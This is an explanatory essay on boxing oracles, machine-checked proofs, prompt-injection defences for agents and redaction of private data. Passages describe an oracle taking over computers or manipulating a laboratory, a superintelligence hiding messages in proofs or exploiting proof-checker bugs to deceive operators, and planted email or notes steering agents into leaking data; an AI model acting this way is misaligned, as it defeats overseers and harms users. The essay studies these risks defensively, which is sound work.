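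The design also excludes any question whose answer people can't learn without the oracle. A hospital might ask whether a treatment works. In 99 cases out of 100, it reads the answer and then decides whether to run a trial. In the remaining case, it must run the trial without seeing the answer, because otherwise the oracle's answer couldn't be scored. For 1,000 treatments, that means about ten compulsory trials, which might be worthwhile.

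But suppose the hospital asks the oracle to invent a treatment. If the answer is erased, nobody sees the drug it describes, so nobody can test it. A robotic laboratory could make and test the drug in secret, but then even an erased answer would affect the world, and the oracle could earn rewards by manipulating the laboratory. The hospital can't ask a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer either, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

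The reward also doesn't restrict how the oracle works out its answer. In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) imagines an AI that lacks the computing power for a long calculation and takes over computers around the world to finish it. The oracle is still rewarded for an accurate answer when that answer is erased, so the counterfactual design doesn't discourage this, and the operators still need a strong box. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs also assume that the oracle pursues the reward they specify, but training could produce a system that pursues something else.

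### Answers that anyone can check

The operators could test the oracle's answers instead of relying on its incentives. Armstrong's companion paper suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, then checking a random sample of the answers. If 1,000 checked answers are all correct, the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. But an oracle that lies once in 100,000 answers would pass this test 99% of the time, and a single lie might be enough to cause serious harm.

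For some questions, people can check every answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 10,403 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 101 and 103 by multiplying them, whether it came from a friend or an enemy. A program can similarly check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program needs no information about how the author found the proof.

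Arbital describes an oracle in which operators give a theorem to a boxed superintelligence, and a separate program checks any proof it produces from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The box outputs only one bit, indicating whether the program has accepted a proof. People could learn little from a "no", because the superintelligence can withhold a proof, but they could very likely trust a "yes".

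Yudkowsky thought this oracle was probably completely safe but, like the foam-covered scissors, of no known use for saving the world. In the comments on SilentCal's post, Matthew Barnett raised a similar objection to oracles in general. He saw no obvious question whose answer would save the world. Another reader suggested asking how to create a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas). Barnett replied that an oracle that understood the question as intended and never deceived anyone would be as hard to build as the safe AGI.

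The theorem oracle avoids Barnett's difficulty, because a formal theorem needs no interpretation and the operators don't need the oracle to be honest. But it is unclear whether enough valuable problems take the form of theorems for the oracle to be useful.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

When Yudkowsky made his objection, experts could take years to write a machine-checkable proof of a deep result, but AI systems can now do it in days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995. Claude's version has 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof, so people can rely on the result without reading those lines.

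In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a given list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, every method takes time of at least 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's method grows only like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*.

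The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the exponential time hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation that an internal Claude model had found, also with a Lean version. Two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs too, so Fortnow was not relying on Lean alone.

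The theorem oracle would have passed on only part of this, a single bit indicating that the hypothesis was false. That is valuable in itself, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Fortnow notes that those problems may still be hard, but researchers need new arguments to show it. They could not have learned from the bit how to solve 3-SAT faster. People learned the method, and found simpler versions of it, by reading the proof. But a superintelligence that could send out a proof of any length would have plenty of room to hide a message in it.

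A theorem can also be about a computer program, and then a single bit may be nearly all the user needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. One result shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be slow, and verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts Claude's output for the project at a billion lines of Rocq, another proof language. The library's owner already has the code, so they can ignore the billion lines and only need to know that the checker accepted them.

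OpenAI and Anthropic both let their AIs output more than a single bit. Claude also found and fixed bugs in some of the libraries, and a repaired program is a much longer message than "yes". These cases show how valuable an output can be when people can check it without trusting its author. The same benefit applies to human authors. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met.

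The old objection is now much weaker, because AI now finds and exploits software bugs easily, and Anthropic argues that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient. A boxed system that could reliably certify important software would be worth having, even if it could do nothing else. The theorem oracle still fails Yudkowsky's test, since proofs about software libraries won't save the world by themselves.

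### What a proof leaves open

The checker has to be correct, and it has to read a file that an untrusted author wrote. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Lean accepted this invalid disproof. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers trace the failure to a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. They fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it.

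According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have that bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The Lean proofs of September and October came after the fix, and an author trying to write a genuine proof is unlikely to stumble on such a bug anyway. A superintelligence trying to deceive its operators would search for one. Using several independent checkers makes its search harder, but Kumar's demonstration suggests that two may not be enough.

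Even a perfect checker establishes only the theorem as stated. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains how engineers state such properties in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. One example is the rule that at most one traffic light is green at any time. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies that rule. The engineer also has to require that each light eventually turns green, but this sets no time limit, so a light could stay red for a year and still meet the requirement.

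Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the statement of what the program should do. Anthropic's result about memory errors, for instance, doesn't establish that the library computes the right values or that it is safe with inputs above the set size. Similarly, a proof that a patched program has no memory errors wouldn't rule out that the patch introduced another kind of fault.

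An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can prove the wrong thing. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes replace a question with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Arbital's oracle can't do this because its operators supply the theorem, but they need someone who can translate what they want into formal mathematics.

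For most work, nobody can state all the requirements in a form that a program can check. A doctor can't write down a theorem that is true exactly when a letter to a frightened patient is clear and kind. A program can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, but not that the teachers will accept it. Many jobs also require action rather than an answer. A shopkeeper whose website fails overnight wants an agent that can log in and repair it.

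## Sandboxes and permissions for AI agents

An agent repairing a shop's website has to read the error log, where any visitor to the site can cause text to appear. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a similar log to explain how much such text should be able to influence an agent. The agent may use it to identify which file failed, but the text shouldn't determine which tool the agent runs next or whether a change counts as approved.

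A sandbox could confine the agent to a copy of the website. This would protect the live site from a bad repair and from any instruction that somebody had planted in the log, but the site would stay broken until the owner woke up and copied the repair across. An office agent often has no copy to work on, because its job is to deal with other people.

### Three ingredients

To answer a customer's email about when her order will arrive, an agent has to read the email, look up the order and send a reply. It therefore needs access to outside content and private data, and a way to send information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over its owner's data.

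The danger arises because a language model receives the owner's request and the customer's email as one long sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish their instructions. If the email contains a request for the owner's private files, the model may send them. Willison named this prompt injection. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Willison lists cases in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave.

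Taking away any one ingredient prevents this kind of theft, but each removal also rules out some ordinary work.

| Ingredient removed | The agent can still | The agent can no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Compare hotels online and email a shortlist | Tell a customer where her order is |
| Outside content | Send staff a rota from the company's own files | Read incoming mail |
| A way to send things out | Summarise the morning's email for its owner | Reply to any of it |

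Theft requires all three ingredients, but other harms require fewer. An agent that reads outside content and can delete files might delete the wrong ones, even if it cannot send anything.

An agent can also have all three ingredients at different times. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a rule that, once the agent reads any untrusted text, permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could misuse. A machine-checked proof shows that the rule is enough to protect against planted instructions that each trigger one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that inspects a secret to decide when to obey. Under this rule, an agent could send out the rota and then read the inbox, but it couldn't read the customer's email and then reply.

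### Cleaning the incoming text

An owner who wants to keep all three ingredients might try to clean outside text before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proved that one class of filters can't do this perfectly.

Each prompt *x* has a harm score *f*(*x*) and counts as safe if that score is below a threshold τ. A filter *D* rewrites each prompt *x* as *D*(*x*). Ideally, the filter would be continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites. It would preserve utility by leaving safe prompts unchanged, so that *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ. It would also be complete, meaning that every rewrite is safe, so that *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt. The theorem is that no filter has all three properties if the harm score is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

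For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The filter must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the filter is continuous, it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, even though its score is not below the threshold.

This failure is mild. A filter that turned every number above 0.5 into exactly 0.5 would let through nothing worse than a borderline prompt. Bhatt and colleagues prove the more worrying result that some prompts remain unsafe after filtering if harm also rises from the border in some direction faster than ℓ(*K* + 1). Here *K* is a limit on how much the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most that the harm score changes per unit of distance the filter moves a prompt.

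The theorem's assumptions exclude many real defences. A filter that blocks suspicious prompts isn't continuous, because it can pass one prompt and reject another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude retraining the model, changing the system's architecture, checking its outputs and asking a person to review them. So the theorem doesn't show that prompt injection is impossible to prevent.

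A filter that sees only the text may be unable to tell a malicious request from a legitimate one, since "Please send the signed contract to this address" could come from the owner's lawyer or from a stranger trying to steal the contract. Attackers can also keep trying. Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

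### Fixing the plan first

The lawyer's request and the stranger's come from different sources, which the software around the model can record. In 2023 Willison proposed using this record to divide the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the owner's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It passes back values, such as a date or an address, which the privileged model can refer to by name but never reads.

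Planted text then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt a value the plan uses. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The plan is to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return a stranger's address, and the agent will send the document there.

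Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL handles a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder. A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and a value derived from another inherits that value's tags. Since the email is untrusted, the address is untrusted too. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy, which here requires a trusted recipient. It sends the reminder if Bob's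 address is already on the owner's list. Otherwise, it can prompt the owner for approval.

The interpreter is ordinary software, so nothing written in the email can make it skip a check. *CaMeLoT* (2026) states that an injection "can only alter the value bound to a variable".

The fixed plan stops many attacks by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office work. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that a plan for the owner's task would never use. For example, a plan to summarise recent payments includes no step that makes a payment. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the step the attacker needs, so safety depends on tracking the values.

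CaMeL's tracking isn't perfect either. Garby and colleagues found cases where its interpreter loses a tag, and they built a system whose tracking has a machine-checked proof.

### What the checks cost

According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop comparatively modest.

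Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with one model and 70.8% with another when its policy checks were off, but 37.5% with each model when they were on. The sample is small, so the 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. Banking is also a hard case because so many of its tasks end in a payment. But another team found a similar drop on AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks. Its own system completed 15 tasks without enforcing its policies and 8 when it enforced them, while CaMeL completed 7.

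Some of this loss is avoidable. In Garby and colleagues' system, the planner can declare in advance that a particular action may use a particular untrusted value. For example, if the owner asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the plan can allow the payment step to use that file. These declarations raised task completion from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54.2% to 64.6% with another. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task, in which the owner asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

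The fixed plan isn't essential. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which a single agent reads and acts as it goes, while a programming language's type system controls where information can flow. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the one attack counted as successful, the agent quoted hotel reviews to a user who was allowed to see them.

All these systems may perform better on AgentDojo than they would in an office. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several other defences on more open-ended tasks, and every defence built on GPT-4o scored well below the undefended agent. The best performer, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% of AgentDyn's tasks.

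### Permissions for one task

Another approach applies the principle of least privilege to each task. The agent can plan freely, but the services it uses accept only the actions that the task requires. An agent summarising a report, for example, gets permission only to read that file. If planted text leads it to try to delete the file, the file service rejects the request.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) compared broad and narrow permissions in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model had read text planted to mislead it, the experiment recorded the model's next request and submitted it under both sets of permissions. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action under broad permissions, and none did under narrow permissions. The models were just as easy to fool in both conditions and chose 2,054 forbidden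 actions in total, but under narrow permissions the services blocked those actions without blocking any request that the task permitted.

Hagverdiyev tested five small models, wrote the permissions by hand for tasks known in advance, and didn't check whether the agents' final answers were correct. The result therefore doesn't show that permissions can make agents safer without making them less useful. In an office, a person or a program has to work out the right permissions from a request like "sort out Thursday's meeting". Permissions that are too narrow will block the work, and permissions that are too broad will let an attack through.

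Permission to make payments also doesn't specify whom the agent may pay. A stricter design ties each approval to one exact action. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which an agent forwarding an invoice to a manager sees only a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The approval covers that invoice and that recipient, and a separate program blocks sending if either has changed. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this system cut successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

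Requiring exact approval can reduce usefulness much more. The strictest setting of *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reduced harmless task completion by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate test, agents completed 9 or 10 more tasks under a looser setting than under an exact one, and the researchers saw no unsafe action in 864 runs. So at least part of the loss came from requiring more precision than was needed for safety in those tests.

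An agent that asks its owner for approval whenever it is unsure may ask so often that the owner starts approving requests without reading them. Willison points out that this can happen to even the most cautious people, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

### Agents that use a screen

Designs like CaMeL work best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as "send this email to this person". "Click at this point on the screen" has no clear meaning because the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the cursor.

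*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents by having the planner write the whole plan before anything reads the screen. The plan therefore has to allow for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a program that is already open. Plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for an AgentDojo task.

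An undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks whose results a program could check. The adapted CaMeL solved 57% of those with five attempts at each, and 28% with one. The higher figure assumes that somebody can pick out the attempt that worked. On another set of 60 tasks, telling the planner to observe, check and then act raised the number solved within three attempts from 11 to 35. A misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of the plan, but it couldn't add a new one.

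*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that shows the planner only the parts of the screen that its rules identify as trusted, such as a program's own menus. When the agent needs a value from a hidden part, the system checks that value against a trusted source. In one set of tasks with planted instructions, SA-CUA completed 86.2% and the adapted CaMeL completed 18.5%, and no attack succeeded against either. The undefended agent completed 95.4%, but on 46.2% of the tasks an attack succeeded in at least one of three runs.

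### Paying an invoice and obeying an email

Suppose the owner says, "Pay the attached invoice." The request specifies the action, and the agent needs only an amount and an account number from the document. The invoice is from a paper supplier, for £1,840. The company's records show an unpaid order for that amount and the account that the supplier has always used. The software compares the invoice with these records and pays only if the amount and account number match. If somebody has altered the account number, the software doesn't pay, so an attacker can delay the payment but can't redirect it.

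The check works because the invoice does not influence what the software checks for. Checking only the account number's format would not be enough, since a thief's account number has the right format too. Asking a second model whether the account looks genuine would also be risky because, as Seip and colleagues point out, an untrusted value can contain text written to persuade the model to accept it.

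The owner might instead say, "Do what this email asks." The email could contain a request for a meeting, a refund or a copy of the customer list, and the software has no record of what the request should be to check it against. A plan written in advance would need a branch for every tool, and permissions broad enough for any legitimate request would also allow malicious ones. Garby and colleagues saw this problem when they tested CaMeL with its policy checks off. Told to read a file and follow its instructions, the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, and two attacks succeeded.

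This coupling is fundamental if the system has only the text of the email to go on. But the owner can read the email and tell the agent, "He wants the March report, so send it to him." The agent can then check the address against the owner's contacts. For this reason, SA-CUA includes a step that returns vague requests to the user.

Seip and colleagues measured how much the wording of an instruction matters. A specific instruction named both the procedure and the value to use, a loose one only described what to do, and a generic one let the untrusted content determine the value.

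| Instruction | Undefended agent | Adapted CaMeL | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 100% | 37.3% | 98.7% |
| Loose | 97.4% | 9.0% | 83.3% |
| Generic | 83.3% | 2.4% | 69.0% |

These completion rates are for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. SA-CUA's last figure overstates its performance, because its checker rejected every generic instruction and the researchers supplied the loose version instead. The undefended agent completed the most tasks, but attacks succeeded on 44% of its tasks even with specific instructions.

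Some researchers openly accept the loss of usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers propose designs for agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

### Tasks that nobody can check

A defended agent can fail at a task even when the user's request is precise. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. The undefended agent completes the task, but SA-CUA can't because it has no trusted source for the number.

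Seip and colleagues found that several tasks in two standard benchmarks require the agent to act on untrusted information that it can't verify. No system can complete these tasks with SA-CUA's guarantees unless it asks the user. A benchmark that counts them as failures penalises the agent for refusing to guess.

Such tasks explain only part of SA-CUA's losses. On 99 harmless web tasks, it completed about half, compared with about 91% for the undefended agent. Depending on which model wrote its rules, they hid 62% to 77% of the trustworthy screen elements, and the agent often failed because it couldn't find a button. Better rules could prevent those failures without weakening the guarantee. The payment to Whole Foods would instead need a new source of evidence, such as a bank's directory of verified accounts.

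The owner could instead rely on a model that is hard to fool. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards, and it resisted all ten while completing every task. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to somebody impersonating a colleague. Ten attacks are too few to establish how often Opus 5 fails, since a model that fell for one such attack in four would still resist all ten about 6% of the time.

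## Redacting what the system is told

An agent cannot send out a sales report it has never seen, even if someone tries to trick it. Redaction applies this idea to parts of a document. A person or program removes the private details before the system reads the rest. Deciding which details to remove is difficult because a harmless fact can become revealing when combined with another. Statisticians faced this problem with published averages long before language models existed.

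### Two inches shorter than average

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that nobody should learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful databases cannot in general meet this goal.

Their example is a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose somebody knows that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. On its own, this reveals little about her height. But if the database gives that average as 5 feet 6 inches, they can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4. This works even if she isn't in the database, so deleting her record wouldn't help.

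The general proof constructs a similar hint for almost any database and any secret. Suppose a hospital plans to publish whether most of its patients are over 60, and outsiders think either answer equally likely. The secret is whether a patient called Maria has diabetes. An insider tells an adversary only whether the answers to these two questions are the same. The adversary learns nothing about Maria from this hint until the hospital publishes its statistic, and can then work out whether she has diabetes. For longer secrets, Dwork and Naor extract a string of nearly random bits from many published answers and use it to scramble the secret. Adding noise to the answers doesn't defeat the method as long as most of them stay correct.

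Dwork and Naor admit that this adversary is "arguably contrived". Their theorem, like Stadler and colleagues' later one about representations, shows that a harmful case exists, not that such cases are common. Still, the height example requires only a casual remark about a famous person. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended reader has the key, whereas the analyst and the adversary read the same statistics from a public database.

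### Limiting what one record adds

Dwork and Frank McSherry responded by changing the goal. Their standard, differential privacy, doesn't promise that publication will do no harm. It promises that any result would have been almost as likely without a particular person's record. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

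Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 0, the output can't depend on the records at all.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. The true number is 7 including Maria, or 6 without her. The clinic adds a random whole number to the count. This number is 0 with probability 1/3, and the probability halves with each step away from 0 in either direction.

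| Published count | Probability with Maria's record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other, so *e*^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. An adversary who knows about the other six patients and thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria is the seventh can never become more than two-thirds confident.

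The published count is off by 1.3 on average, which matters a lot for a count of 7 but hardly at all for a count of 7,000. Strengthening the protection by lowering the factor from 2 to 1.1 would raise the average error to about 10, which would be acceptable for the national health service but not for the small clinic. The guarantee is also weaker for groups. If five relatives all have records in the database, the factor of 2 becomes 2⁵, or 32.

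Differential privacy doesn't protect Terry Gross's height, because a slightly noisy average for a whole nation is still accurate. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork describes what it measures as the added risk from taking part in a database. *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, connects this to what an organisation can reasonably be held responsible for. A charity that limits what a donor's gift adds to its published figures still can't prevent people from drawing conclusions about that donor from figures that would have been the same without that gift.

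### Cleaning a single document

A doctor who asks a language model about one patient wants an answer that depends heavily on that patient's record, so a procedure whose output barely depends on any one record can't provide it. The alternatives are to add noise to the words of the record or to remove the details that identify the patient.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared these approaches on interviews Anthropic had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. In an earlier attack, an AI agent with web search had traced 53 of the published transcripts to the interviewee or to a small group that included them, such as a paper's co-authors. Li and colleagues cleaned those 53 transcripts in several ways and had three language models search the web for the speakers again. They measured usefulness by how much of a set of 4,758 pairs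 of facts another model could recover. Each pair linked something about the speaker's background to something the speaker said.

| Cleaning method | Paired facts recovered | Speakers identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing names, dates and similar identifiers | 95.6% | 26–40 |
| One rewrite by a language model, with minimal instructions | 87.0% | 11–18 |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 66.3% | 10–12 |
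| AURA, Li and colleagues' method | 72.0–76.1% | 0–7 |
| Word-by-word noise, weakest setting | 59.3% | 4–10 |
| Word-by-word noise, strongest setting | 0% | 0 |

The ranges in the last column cover the three attackers and, for AURA, different rewriting models. AURA first searches the web for details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project. It masks those details, writes several sets of vaguer replacements, and chooses among them mainly by how little they reveal.

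AURA kept more information than the earlier rewriting method and exposed fewer people, so part of the earlier method's loss came from its design. AURA still loses some information, mostly facts about the speaker. In one version, the judge could recover 95.1% of the facts about what people said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. This would affect a researcher studying what professionals think of AI less than one studying whether junior chemists think differently from senior ones.

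The 53 speakers were the easiest of the 1,250 to find, so the identification rates would be lower for the whole collection. But *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that text that is safe when released can become identifiable as outside information accumulates, which is Dwork and Naor's problem again. Writing style may also identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) warns that a provider may be able to link prompts to their authors even after a proxy service has removed internet addresses and similar data.

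### Why placeholders often work

A redaction program can replace each name with a label, use the same label every time that name appears, and put the names back into the answer. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared this method with cruder ones on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long passages. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, scored 0.73 with the original text and 0.70 with consistent labels. It scored 0.58 when every name became a general category, such as "city", and 0.52 when every name became the same blank marker.

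Suppose that in a story, Ana gives Ben a key and Ben lends it to Carla. If the names become Person 1, Person 2 and Person 3, a model can still work out that Person 3 has the key. If they all become "[REDACTED]", it can't. Consistent labels preserve the answer to any question that depends only on which mentions refer to the same person. Some of the measured gap may come from scoring, since software can't restore the right name from a blank marker, but a user would have the same problem.

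The labels also need to match across documents. According to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), the open tools for clinical notes were built to handle one note at a time. If Person 1 in Monday's note is Person 4 in Tuesday's, a model may treat one patient as two.

Labels fail when the answer depends on what the replaced word means. In a question about solar eclipses, Deußer and colleagues' tool replaced the Earth and the Sun with numbered locations, and the model gave the wrong answer. In another question, the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, but with both prices replaced by labels, the model answered that it had fallen. On RGB, which tests whether a model can answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.32.

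Much of this damage was avoidable, because the Sun and exchange rates are not private information. Results also vary with the task. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts were about as useful as the originals for the tasks they tested.

### Ages and rare diagnoses

A doctor can usually do without a patient's name, but often has to reason from the patient's age. A fever in a three-week-old baby calls for urgent assessment in hospital, while the same fever in a healthy three-year-old usually doesn't. Replacing both ages with the placeholder "Age 1" hides this difference. Replacing the baby's age with "under one month" keeps the difference visible and reveals less than a date of birth would. But the designer has to know which age boundaries matter, and these differ between medical questions.

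Some evidence suggests that models need personal details less often than one might expect. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least information that would still get a good answer. Their program could delete each personal detail, make it vaguer or keep it. It started with the most heavily redacted prompt and restored details until the answer was good enough. For everyday prompts, it could delete 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer when the model was GPT-5, but it could delete only 19.3% when the model had half a billion parameters.

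In medical exam questions put to GPT-4.1 nano, the program could delete the patient's age in 109 of 113 cases. Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine of their models had answered correctly five times in a row, and those are probably the questions where a model can most easily do without a detail. A doctor's hardest cases are more likely to depend on a single detail, so the result may be weaker evidence against the example of the feverish baby than it seems.

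Deußer and colleagues found that the more capable models lost the most from redaction, which appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings. But Deußer and colleagues' tool replaced every detail it recognised, including those the answer depended on, while Zhou and colleagues' program could keep them. Weak models also had less performance to lose. Together, the two results suggest that a capable model can do without most personal details but performs much worse without the ones the answer depends on.

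It is hard to tell in advance which details a model needs. Zhou and colleagues' program judges a redacted prompt partly by comparing its answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the model must first see every detail. They therefore also asked models to choose the redactions themselves. On a set of legal questions, GPT-4.1 did not need 401 of the 402 details. When it chose what to redact, it deleted none of them and made 380 vaguer.

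A rare diagnosis is harder to redact than an age. Suppose only 20 people in a country have a certain disease. Naming it narrows the search to those 20, and mentioning the patient's job may be enough to identify them. Calling it "a genetic disorder" hides who the patient is, but also removes the information that determines the treatment. If the advice depends on the exact disease, and the recipient can find out who has it, no wording will both protect the patient and get the advice. The hospital would have to run the model on its own computers or find a recipient it trusts.

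*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem extends to ordinary medical records. US law lets hospitals share notes after removing 18 kinds of identifier. Jiang and colleagues did this to 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and trained a small language model to predict which part of the city each patient lived in. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.78 with the full notes, 78.35 with the identifiers removed and 58.57 with only the diagnosis.

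Removing the identifiers therefore hid very little about where patients lived, but knowing a patient's neighbourhood is not enough to identify them. To find individuals, the researchers predicted six attributes, including sex and type of insurance, and picked at random from the patients who matched. They assumed the attacker had a list of all the hospital's patients. At best, this method found the right person 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as the best baseline without a language model. In a public dataset of about 50,000 patients, that rate would expose roughly 170 people.

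Predictions from the diagnosis alone were only a little better than guessing, so most of the clues were elsewhere in the notes. A doctor may not need all of them. Jiang and colleagues imagine a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage, a hobby that suggests she lives in a wealthy neighbourhood. Her doctor would want to know that she rides horses, but not which kind of riding she prefers.

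### Removing too much

Redaction programs also delete text that identifies nobody. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, had physicians help review 500 such mistakes from each of several programs. Of each 500, 14 to 89 changed something clinically relevant in referral letters to rheumatologists, compared with 252 to 444 in hospital discharge summaries. The physicians rated most of these changes as severe.

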